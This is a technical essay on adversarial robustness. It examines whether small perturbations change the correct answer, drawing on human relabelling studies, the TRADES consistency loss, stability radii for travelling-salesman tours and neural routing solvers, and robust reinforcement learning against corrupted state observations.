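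An undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of the digits that people had relabelled at ε = 0.3, while an adversarially trained network never did. Agreement fell as the training ε increased. Networks trained at ε = 0.2 did worse than the undefended network on digits altered by 0.3 or more, so they were over-robust even to changes larger than those used in training. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images improved agreement, but networks trained with a large ε still did worse than the undefended one.

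Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits, and hardly any that are halfway between an 8 and a 3. A model can therefore rely on features that predict the digit in this dataset but don't define it. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains useful after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

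### Why no simple distance matches the labels

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, so shrinking ε until no alteration changes the label can also exclude harmless ones. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows this with two altered CIFAR-10 photographs. A change of Euclidean length 1.12 makes a ship look like a car at first glance, while a change of length 1.2 leaves a horse clearly recognisable. A limit of 1.15 would allow the misleading change to the ship and exclude the harmless change to the horse.

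A better distance would avoid this. Call a distance d aligned with the right answers if every input is closer to all inputs with the same answer than to any input with a different one:

$$d(x,x_1)<d(x,x_2)\quad\text{whenever}\quad c(x_1)=c(x)\ \text{ and }\ c(x_2)\ne c(x)$$

Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance for digits, a program can keep one labelled example of each of the ten digits, measure the distance from a new image to each example, and copy the label of the closest. By definition, the closest example always has the right label, so the program never makes a mistake. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 if the classifier puts two images in the same class and 1 if it doesn't.

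Anyone who could specify exactly the right perturbation set for every photograph would no longer need to train a classifier. Under any distance that doesn't produce those sets, some change that alters the correct answer is at least as close to the original as one that preserves it. A small ε therefore leaves out harmless changes that a model should withstand, while a large ε includes changes that it should respond to.

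The lemma only rules out an exact match. An approximate distance may still be good enough, and some perturbation sets, such as the mirrored maps in routing, don't need a distance.

### Distance between classes

It takes less work to compare ε with the distance between differently labelled images in the dataset. If two such images are at most 2ε apart, their ε-balls overlap, and no classifier can give both labels to a point in the overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances on four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

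| Dataset | Twice the usual ε | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After excluding a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, every gap is larger than 2ε. Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no errors under perturbations of up to r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. It works because an altered image x′ is at most r from its original class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other. They conclude from this that the trade-off on image data is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

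Their experiments give some support to the idea that the training methods are to blame. A TRADES network with β = 6 reached 98.93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 84.46% on the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised its accuracy under a ten-step attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left natural accuracy almost unchanged. On SVHN, with β = 3, dropout raised natural accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%.

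But the theorem only shows that a classifier can keep the original label throughout the ball. People may see something else in the altered image. MNIST has a gap of 0.737, which is more than 2 × 0.3, so it passes the distance test at ε = 0.3. Yet people gave a different label to 21% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues' program altered by that amount. The classifier in the theorem would wrongly give those digits their original labels.

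The distance test misses these cases because it only compares images in the dataset. A digit halfway between an 8 and a 3 may lie well inside the ball around the 8 without resembling any of those images. The usual distance also overstates how different photographs look to a person. It is the largest difference at any pixel, so a single bright spot in the background can put two nearly identical pictures far apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the underlying distribution from samples, and that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness beyond the data.

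If some balls do overlap, the next question is how many errors this forces. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…*, showed how to compute the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on a given dataset. They list every group of differently labelled examples whose balls share a common point. Write pᵥ for the weight of example v in the dataset and qᵥ for the probability that the classifier gets v right under attack. The best possible robust accuracy is

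$$\max_q\ \sum_v p_vq_v\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{v\in e}q_v\le 1\ \text{ for every such group } e$$

The constraint holds because the probabilities of all labels at the common point can't add up to more than 1. Take three equally common examples from different classes. If each pair of balls overlaps but all three share no point, the classifier can get each example right half the time, so the lowest error is ½. If all three balls share a point, the three probabilities must sum to at most 1, so the lowest error is ⅔, but checking only pairs would still give ½.

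The exact calculation is very slow on large datasets, so Dai and colleagues also give bounds that are faster to compute. Like the simpler distance test, the exact calculation keeps the original labels and doesn't account for images outside the dataset. A result of zero means that some classifier can keep every original label under attack, even if V is large.

### People on attacked photographs

CIFAR-10 passes the distance test, since its smallest gap is almost seven times the usual ε, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within that ε changed what people saw. They showed three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model misclassified. Each gave a label and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

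An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the full test set of 10,000. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong class that the model predicted. The researchers call these images deceptive. The rest showed no clear object.

The estimate that people label 90.46% of attacked images correctly assumes that they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right. They correctly labelled about 64% of the other 2,629. But they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the benchmark, the estimate for people rose to 96.46%, and the model's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

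The study was small, and all three people belonged to the research team. It also can't detect over-robustness, because it left out every attacked image that the model still gave its original label. Some of those images may have changed class too, in which case the benchmark counted the model's wrong answers as correct.

Other evidence at the same limit is anecdotal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked photographs and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain. He also found that an earlier attack on the same defence had mistakenly changed pixels by up to 160/255 instead of 8/255, which is a good reason to check the size of the changes before asking anyone to label the images.

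*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that, at 8/255, people could tell more than 80% of the time that an image had been altered. We can infer little about V from this figure, because someone can notice that a picture of a cat is grainy and still see a cat.

### The search decides what people see

Random noise is a poor way to choose images for relabelling. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using larger photographs from nine animal categories. Random changes of Euclidean length 30 barely affected which animal people saw, and changes of the same length found by gradient search on an ordinary network also had little effect. When the search used an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

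The changes could also steer people towards a chosen animal, which they picked 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. They saw each image for only a fifth of a second, but viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference. The limit of 30 was ten times the one used to train the network, so the 90% doesn't apply to the usual benchmarks. The result still shows that someone who relabels only random perturbations, or only attacks on an ordinary network, may conclude that V is near zero when it is large.

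A robust network can therefore help to find candidates, but it can't replace the people who label them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two proposed classes. On the pictures made using a given classifier, that classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority vote of the other participants matched a participant's choice at least 85% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, but the altered images in a relabelling study are too.

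*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) divides the perturbation ball into images that keep their label for a person and images that don't, using the predictions of the model being trained in place of a person's judgment. It does so because human labels are too slow and expensive to collect during training, and because attacks on robust models tend to produce images that look like the class the model now predicts. The model's predictions may be adequate for training, but they can't establish how often a person's answer changes, because an over-robust model would keep its prediction on images that a person would label differently.

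A fall in accuracy at a larger ε isn't reliable evidence of changed labels either. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training limit on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255, the natural accuracy of TRADES fell from 80.53% to 75.30%. They attribute such losses to images like an altered frog that partly resembles a deer but keeps the label "frog". But accuracy under an attack of 16/255 also fell, from 19.27% to 10.10%. That accuracy is measured against the original labels, which were also used in training, so changed labels alone can't explain this drop, and something else probably went wrong in training as well.

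For text, other models can sometimes substitute for people. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested models on tasks that involve choosing among options, such as deciding whether a message is spam. They gave each altered task to two outside language models that hadn't seen the correct answer, and accepted the alteration only if both still gave that answer. For the model used to construct the attacks, at least one alteration caused a wrong decision on 69.7% of the tasks. Counting only accepted alterations cut this almost in half, to 36.6%. This figure may be too low, because the check also rejects alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged but cause one of the outside models to answer wrongly. For the final benchmark, people reviewed every edited text.

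### Data from a known source

If the data come from an artificial source with known probabilities, a program can compute the right answer for every altered input. Gosch and colleagues did this for graphs in which a model predicts the class of each node from its features and its links. They generated graphs of 1,000 nodes as follows:

1. Give each node one of two classes by tossing a fair coin.
2. Draw its 21 features from a normal distribution around the average for its class. The feature strength K is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.
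3. Link each pair of nodes with probability 0.63% if they have the same class and 0.15% if they don't.

A node then has about four links on average, roughly as many as in a well-known citation graph. Because the probabilities are known, Bayes' rule gives the most probable class for any node, before and after an alteration. Their theorem that accuracy and robustness need not conflict also used this Bayes-optimal classifier as its reference.

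Single links matter a lot because each link to a node of class A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, and each link to a node of class B divides them by 4.2. Suppose the classes are equally large and a node has two links to A and one to B. The links then favour A by about 4.2 to 1. Adding one link to B makes the odds even, so the answer depends on the node's features. Adding a second makes the links favour B by about 4.2 to 1.

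Gosch and colleagues measured V by linking each test node to a few nodes of the other class and checking whether its most probable class changed. The table shows the share of nodes for which it did.

| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new link | 11.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Two new links | 31.2% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Three new links | 53.8% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
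| Two more than the node already had | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |
| Best accuracy from features alone | 59.0% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |

At K = 1, a single new link changes the right class of 9.1% of nodes, and three new links change it for 46.8%. At K = 5, the features alone almost determine the class, so the links have little effect. A perturbation set that rarely changes the right class in one dataset can therefore change it often in another. The percentages are lower bounds because the researchers tried only one way of adding each number of links.

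With the right answers known, over-robustness becomes a measurable quantity. Gosch and colleagues count how many link changes a model withstands before its answer changes, divide by the number of links the node has, and average over nodes. Call this R_all. R_same is the same average, but the count stops when the right class changes. The over-robust share is

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R_{\text{same}}}{R_{\text{all}}}$$

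Suppose a node has four links. The right class changes when the third new link is added, and the model's answer changes when the fifth is added. The model withstands four changes, but only the first two leave the right class unchanged. For this node alone, R_all is 1 and R_same is ½, so half of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

At K = 0.5, with as many changes allowed as the node has links, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph model. This is partly because the network doesn't use the known classes of neighbouring nodes when predicting. Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which starts from the known labels and the network's own predictions, then repeatedly mixes each node's class scores with those of its neighbours. This reduced the over-robust share to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy.

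The share also depends on the attack. The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack, which linked each node to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features. A stronger attack made the network change its answer sooner, which lowered the share of over-robustness to 11.4%. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget.

The process that generated a real graph is unknown, so the same calculation can't be done there. On a citation graph, Gosch and colleagues found that a typical paper with a single link kept its predicted topic through more than ten link changes. They suspect over-robustness, but they can't measure it without knowing the correct topic after each change.

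## Work out what a consistency term does when the answer changes

When an input and its altered copy have different right answers, the damage from a consistency term depends on β, which of the two inputs are in the training data, and how often each appears. An example with only two inputs is enough to calculate the damage.

### Two inputs with different right answers

Suppose the right answer is A for input x₁ and B for input x₂, and an adversary can turn either input into the other. The model can output any probabilities for each input, so only the loss determines what it learns.

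If only x₁ is in the training data, the TRADES loss is the cross-entropy for A at x₁ plus β times the divergence between the outputs at x₁ and x₂. Both parts are zero only if the model gives A a probability of 1 at x₁ and returns the same output at x₂. A model with zero loss is therefore also certain of A at x₂, where A is wrong. Without the consistency term, the loss would not depend on the output at x₂, and the model might still answer x₂ correctly by generalising from other examples.

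Now suppose the data contain both inputs equally often, each with its right label. Let p be the probability of the right answer at each input. The outputs are then (p, 1 − p) at x₁ and (1 − p, p) at x₂, and the average loss is

$$\ell(p)=-\ln p+\beta(2p-1)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that is right and certain on both inputs has an infinite loss, because the second term grows without limit as p approaches 1. To find the best p, write it as ½ + d. For small d, the cross-entropy is about ln 2 − 2d + 2d² and the divergence is about 8d². Their weighted sum is lowest at

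$$p\approx\frac12+\frac{1}{2+8\beta}$$

This gives 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.52 at β = 6, and solving the equation numerically gives the same values. The loss is convex in the two outputs, so the model can't do better by treating the inputs differently.

The right answer still has the highest probability on both inputs, so in theory accuracy doesn't suffer. But at β = 6 it leads by only four percentage points, and a small training error can put a wrong answer ahead. The probabilities are also badly wrong, since the right answer should have probability 1 on both inputs.

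The balance matters too. If x₁ appears three times as often as x₂, the loss favours A on both.

| β | Equal weights: right answer on each input | Weights 3 to 1: A on x₁ | Weights 3 to 1: B on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At a very large β, the model has to return the same output on both inputs, and the best single output matches the label frequencies, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The model then gets x₂ wrong, even though the data contain x₂ with its correct label. This error starts at β ≈ 0.28, where the probability of B on x₂ drops below one half. That is well below the range of 1 to 10 that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

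A real network can't set each output independently, so its probabilities will differ from these. The table shows what the loss rewards.

### Four cities and a small move

The same thing happens on a map with just four cities, where only three different loops are possible. City A is at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 2) and D at (−0.01, 1), so D is slightly nearer to A than to B. Then D moves to (0.01, 1), which is slightly nearer to B.

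| Tour | Length before the move | Length after the move |
|---|---|---|
| D between A and C | 6.6433 | 6.6574 |
| D between B and C | 6.6574 | 6.6433 |
| D between A and B | 7.3006 | 7.3006 |

The move is only 1% of the width of the map, but it changes the best tour, replacing two of its four roads (AD and BC) with AC and BD.

After starting at B and going to A, a solver must choose between D and C. The right choice is D on the old map and C on the new one. This has the same form as the two-input problem, so if both maps are equally common in training and β is 6, the loss is lowest when the solver makes the right choice with a probability of only 0.52.

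No perturbation limit is small enough to preserve the best tour on every map, because if D starts closer to the vertical line through C, an even shorter move changes the best tour. Maps with different best tours meet at a boundary, here the line where the two tours are equally long, whereas photographs of cats and dogs may have a gap between them.

The example also shows that a wrong answer can be nearly as good as the right one. If a solver keeps the old tour after the move, its tour is only 0.21% longer than the best one. The difference is small because the best tour changes exactly where two tours tie, and the move goes just past that boundary. For comparison, POMO's optimality gap on maps of 100 cities was 1.07% with one tour per map.

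Keeping the old tour adds more distance when D moves farther. If D goes from (−0.3, 1) to (0.3, 1), the old tour is 6.5% longer than the new best one. *Quality of solutions for perturbed combinatorial optimization problems* measures this kind of loss with an accuracy function, which gives the largest relative error of an old solution when every weight may change by up to a certain percentage. If traffic can lengthen or shorten every road on the four-city map by 1%, the old tour can be up to 0.89% longer than the best one. The distance that the cities move also limits the extra length. These limits apply only while the old plan is still allowed, which it isn't if the van would be even one crate over its capacity.

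### The case against using TRADES for routing

Zhou and colleagues considered TRADES as a defence for neural solvers and rejected it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Routing problems are discrete, so changing a small part of an instance can change the best solution a lot.
2. No theorem guarantees that a small change leaves the best solution as it was.
3. Attacks on routing solvers have no imperceptibility limit, unlike attacks on photographs, which have to be too small for people to notice.
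4. An instance and its altered copy therefore generally have different best solutions, so "it does not make sense" to train for similar outputs.

Discreteness is a weaker reason than it seems, because image labels are also discrete and the coordinates of a city are continuous. A map has a finite number of tours, and the length of each one changes gradually as the cities move. So if one tour is strictly shorter than all the others, it stays the shortest under any sufficiently small movement. Discreteness does matter for customer demands, which are whole numbers in these experiments, so even the smallest possible change can make the old plan invalid.

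The lack of a guarantee is a problem only if a single limit must hold for all maps. The four-city example shows that no such limit exists, but each map with a unique best tour has its own limit, called its stability radius.

Zhou and colleagues also write that a small change to a single city "may induce a totally different optimal solution". This may happen, but a theorem in *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (Chatterjee and Ray, 2024) suggests that it is not typical of large random maps. Chatterjee and Ray start with a map of n random cities and make n new maps, each with a different city moved to a new random place. To compare the best tours of two maps, they count the roads that belong to only one of the tours and divide by n.

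Chatterjee and Ray prove that, with high probability, nearly all the new tours lie close to one of at most K tours, even though the city may move right across the map. K depends on how strictly one defines "close" and "nearly all" but not on n. If every move led to a totally different tour, there would be about n very different tours. The theorem doesn't establish how large K is or whether the original tour is among the K. It also doesn't cover a small share of the moves, which are the ones an adversary would look for.

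David Aldous conjectured a stronger property, that on large random maps, any tour that differs from the best one in a fixed share of its roads is also longer by a fixed percentage. When there are many cities, moving one changes the length of the old tour by only a tiny percentage, so the old tour stays close to optimal. If the conjecture holds, the new best tour would typically share almost all of its roads with the old one.

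The argument depends most on the missing imperceptibility limit, which is a choice of perturbation set. Zhou and colleagues move the cities along the gradient with a step size drawn at random between 1 and 100. If a city leaves the unit square, they rescale the coordinates to fit. They see no benefit in keeping the changes small, because every altered map is still a valid routing problem, whereas a photograph altered without limit may show nothing. Varied maps may also help a solver to generalise.

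Such large changes usually alter the best tour, so their conclusion is right for the attacks they study. But it is too strong as a claim about routing in general. For example, a solver should give the same tour for a map and its mirror image.

Their other objection is that TRADES needs correct labels, and solvers such as POMO are trained without them. But TRADES uses the label only in the cross-entropy on the unaltered input. One could replace that cross-entropy with POMO's reinforcement-learning loss and keep the consistency term.

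### How far the best tour stays the best

The stability radius of a solution is the largest amount by which all the costs can change at once, in any direction, without another solution becoming better. *Computing algorithms for determination of the radius of stability in choice problems* (Gordeev, Leont'ev and Sigal, 1983) describes a numerical algorithm for finding it in the travelling salesman problem. The related stability region contains all the cost changes that leave a tour optimal, including large changes in directions that don't make another tour better. *Exact and Approximate Stability of Solutions to Traveling Salesman Problems* (Niendorf and Girard, 2018) computes this region.

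Chakravarti and Wagelmans (1997), in *Calculation of Stability Radii for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, give a condition that any such radius must satisfy. For an optimal tour τ*, it simplifies to

$$\rho=\min_{\tau\ne\tau^*}\frac{c(\tau)-c(\tau^*)}{|\tau\,\triangle\,\tau^*|}$$

Here c is the length of a tour, and the denominator counts the roads in only one of the two tours. The worst change lengthens every road that is only in τ* and shortens every road that is only in the competing tour. Roads in both tours don't affect the comparison.

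On the four-city map, the second-shortest tour is 0.0141 longer than the shortest, and the two tours differ in four roads. The radius is therefore 0.0141/4, or about 0.0035. If each road's length changes by less than that, the shortest tour stays the shortest.

The radius also gives a safe distance for moving cities. If one city moves by a distance δ, no road's length changes by more than δ, so D can safely move by 0.0035 in any direction. If all the cities move, both ends of a road can shift, so the safe distance is half as large. These limits are conservative. D has to move 0.01 to reach the boundary, because moving a single city can't change all four roads in the worst way at once.

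Chakravarti and Wagelmans also cover the case where only some costs are uncertain. If only the three roads from D can change, just two of the four differing roads count, so the radius doubles to about 0.0071.

Chakravarti and Wagelmans define the radius for a solution that only has to stay within a given percentage of the optimum. If the four-city tour may be up to 1% longer than the best tour, its radius grows from 0.0035 to about 0.020 when all the roads may change. So if a slightly longer tour is acceptable on this map, it is reasonable to ask for the same tour under much larger changes to the roads.

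The radius is hard to compute. Chakravarti and Wagelmans's method solves the original problem repeatedly with altered costs, and their bound on the number of solves grows with the square of the number of uncertain costs. If all 4,950 roads on a map of 100 cities have uncertain costs, the bound is about 24.5 million solves. They also cite proofs that a fast method for computing the radius, even with a single uncertain road, would give a fast method for the original problem. A fast way to compute the radius is therefore unlikely to exist for the travelling salesman problem.

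This makes the exact radius a poor way to choose perturbations for training. Proving that the old tour is still the best everywhere in a ball may take millions of solves, while finding the best tour on one altered map takes only one. That tour can then serve as the map's correct answer.

Some tests need less computation but can miss safe changes. In 2011, Ivanko proved sufficient conditions under which a best tour remains best when someone adds or removes cities or changes travel costs, and gave algorithms that check them in polynomial time. The tour may still be best when these conditions fail.

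Maps with very stable tours also tend to be easier to solve. A map is γ-stable if its best tour remains the only best one when any of the distances are multiplied by factors between 1 and γ. According to *Shortest path queries, graph partitioning and covering problems* (2018), a standard linear program that can be solved in polynomial time finds the exact length of the best tour for any 1.8-stable map. The consistency assumption is therefore safest on maps where a neural solver is least necessary. The four-city map is stable only up to a factor of about 1.004.

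Stability also depends on what counts as the answer. In *On the Calculation of the Stability Radius*, Sotskov, Wagelmans and Werner study factory schedules and point out that any change to a processing time changes the timetable but may leave the best order of operations the same. Similarly, a delivery van stuck in traffic needs new arrival times but not necessarily a new route.

### Comparing two tours step by step

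Even when the best tour stays the same, it's unclear how to compare two outputs. An image classifier returns one list of probabilities over fixed labels, while POMO returns a new list at every step, over only the cities not yet visited.

An extra city changes the size of the list. Suppose an alteration adds a city E, and the solver gives it probability q_E as the next stop. The original output has no entry for E. If one fills in a zero and uses the order of the TRADES code, with the original output first, the divergence can't be lower than

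$$-\ln(1-q_E)$$

If E is the right next stop and the solver gives it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is at least 2.30 before multiplying by β. The solver can avoid this penalty only by never visiting E, but every valid tour must visit it. If the divergence's arguments are swapped, it is infinite for any positive q_E. Geisler and colleagues add cities in this way. A workable consistency term would have to compare only the order of the original cities.

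The same tour can also be written as many different sequences. A loop through n cities can start at any of them and run in either direction, which gives 2n sequences, or 200 for 100 cities. A vehicle routing plan can have many more, because its routes can be listed in any order and each can run either way. A plan with ten routes of at least two customers each can be written as about 3.7 billion sequences.

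A step-by-step divergence treats the same loop travelled in opposite directions as two different answers. Suppose a solver starts at A. On the original map, it gives probabilities of 0.98 to D and 0.01 each to B and C. On the altered map, it goes round the same loop in the opposite direction, so it gives 0.98 to B and 0.01 each to C and D. The divergence at this step is 4.45, although the tour hasn't changed.

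Fixing the starting city removes some of this ambiguity, and so does giving the solver the same partial tour on both maps. Another option is a solver that predicts the probability that each road is in the tour, such as the graph network that Geisler and colleagues attacked. Whether a road is in the tour doesn't depend on the direction of travel.

In vehicle routing, *TRCM* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that ignores order. It adds a predictor to POMO that estimates, for each pair of customers, whether the same vehicle should visit both. The labels come from good reference solutions, and reversing or reordering a route leaves them unchanged. While building a route, the solver favours customers who probably belong with those already on it.

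This predictor's training relies on much the same assumption as TRADES. Jian and colleagues rotate, mirror and rescale the maps, which can't change the best plan, but they also shift the customers slightly and keep the old labels without checking whether the best plan has changed. They also shuffle the demands within each route, which keeps the old plan valid because each vehicle's total load stays the same, but could make a shorter plan possible.

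Removing all the geometric changes lowered the predictor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.807 to 0.789. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the small shifts from that of the harmless rotations. The full method reduced POMO's optimality gap from 2.11% to 1.99% for 100 customers and from 3.67% to 3.28% for 50 customers. However, for 50 customers, it raised the gap from 0.58% to 0.77% when the program also tried eight rotated and mirrored versions of each map.

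Jian and colleagues also reassigned the demands on one fixed map 500 times and measured how much the length of the solver's plan changed. The average change was 0.246 for POMO and 0.197 with their method. Plan length was more stable with their method, but the routing wasn't necessarily better, because the length of the best plan also changes with the demands. They acknowledge that the test doesn't measure optimality gaps.

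### The nearest test so far

Nobody appears to have published a routing solver trained with TRADES. Zhou and colleagues rejected it on theoretical grounds without running it. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the known defences for neural solvers and mention no solver trained with it. For their own defence, they train on a balanced mixture of ordinary and difficult instances and score each solution by its objective value, with no consistency term.

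KL divergence is common in routing, but for a different purpose. *Lifelong Learning with Behavior Consolidation for Vehicle Routing* (2025) stores a solver's earlier outputs and uses the divergence to keep the solver from forgetting them when it trains on new kinds of maps. The old and new outputs are for the same map and the same partial solution, so they have the same right answer. TRADES compares outputs on two different inputs, which may have different right answers.

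The closest experiment uses TRS, a method from image classification that trains several models together to respond differently to the same attack. TRS also adds a smoothness loss that discourages sharp changes around each input. Zhou and colleagues adapted it to three copies of POMO and tested it on 1,000 maps of 100 cities, keeping the best of the three tours for each map. The attacked maps were generated against the original POMO model.

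| Training | Models | Gap on unaltered maps | Gap on attacked maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original POMO | 1 | 0.144% | 35.803% |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 0.255% | 0.295% |
| Adversarial training with varied gradients | 3 | 0.255% | 0.297% |
| TRS | 3 | 0.098% | 0.528% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that TRS does not resolve the trade-off. TRS did much better on unaltered maps than ordinary adversarial training of three models, but it did worse on attacked maps and took about 94 hours to train instead of 32. The method in the third row also makes the models' gradients differ but has no smoothness loss, so the smoothness loss may explain the change.

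If so, it moved the results in the opposite direction from raising β in TRADES on photographs. But this is a single comparison between methods that may differ in other ways. A smoothness loss also doesn't require the same tour on two maps, so the result is weak evidence of how TRADES would do. A direct test would train the same solver with and without a consistency term, then compare the tours from each version with the best tour for the altered map.

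## Decide whether a consistency term still has a use

The argument against TRADES for routing depends on the altered map describing a real change and the solver being free to respond to it. A consistency term, or something close to it, may still be useful when the altered input is a faulty reading of an unchanged world, when the driver has to commit to a route before anyone knows the traffic, or when the change to the map doesn't affect its best tour.

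### When the input is wrong but the world is the same

When someone mistypes an address, the right plan is still the one for the true map. Robots with faulty sensors have the same problem, and researchers have tested consistency terms in that setting.

A robot's controller is a policy, which gives a probability for each possible action in each state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind TRADES, studied an adversary who changes the state that the policy observes but not the true state. For example, a car's position reading may be off by two metres, but the car still moves from its true position. They contrast this with a change in the world itself, such as a robot becoming heavier. The robot then observes its state correctly, but the best action may be different.

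They proved an upper bound on the return that the strongest attack can take away:

$$\max_s\left[V(s)-V_{\text{adv}}(s)\right]\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]r_{\max}$$

V(s) is the expected return from state s without an attack, V_adv(s) is the same under the strongest attack, and B(s) is the set of observations the adversary may show. The policy π gives the action probabilities. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one now, and r_max is the largest reward in a single step.

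The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so lowering the KL divergence lowers this upper bound. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the largest KL divergence between the policy's outputs on the true and altered observations. This is the TRADES consistency term, added to a reinforcement-learning loss instead of a cross-entropy. As in TRADES, the KL divergence has zero gradient at the unaltered input, so a gradient search started there would not move. One of their two solutions is to add noise to the gradient steps.

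The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, but α is 19,802, so the bound is informative only if an attack can't shift the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. The experiments are better evidence. The table shows returns for three simulated robots, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Consistency term |
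|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 733 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

The adversarially trained policies saw attacked observations in half of their training steps and barely learned to move. The consistency term improved the return under attack on all three robots and didn't lower the return when there was no attack. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per robot. Most policies trained with the term still did better under attack.

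Even when a perturbation changes only the policy's reading of the state, there may still be no single right output, because two true states with different best actions can produce the same reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, in which the adversary can make any state look like any other. The first state rewards one action and the other two reward the other. The best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one, because the adversary always shows it a state that calls for the wrong action. A policy that tosses a coin in every state is perfectly consistent and earns 50 in both cases, which is half of what the best ordinary policy earns without an attack.

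Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, rule out such cases with a consistency assumption, which requires every observation in the ε-ball around a state to have the same best action as the state itself. They prove that the best ordinary policy is then also the best under attack, so return and robustness don't conflict. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) builds the same restriction into the definition of the adversary.

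How often the assumption fails depends on where two actions tie. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the exceptional states make up a share of roughly εᵈ, where d is the number of input dimensions, which fits ties at isolated points. But if two neighbouring regions have different best actions, the ties normally form a boundary between them, like the line in the four-city example. The share of states within ε of a boundary is proportional to ε, so a large ε can include many states.

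The assumption is plausible for their experiments on four Atari games, where the adversary could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. A ball is still in the same place after such a change. On the hardest game, RoadRunner, an ordinary network scored 41,492 without an attack and 0 with one. The earlier method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which penalises changes in the preferred action, scored 33,380 without an attack and 20,482 with one. The new method scored 49,700 and 43,286. The difference under attack was much smaller when both methods used a search that overestimates the worst case instead of one that may miss it. The earlier method then scored 44,960 and the new one 48,230.

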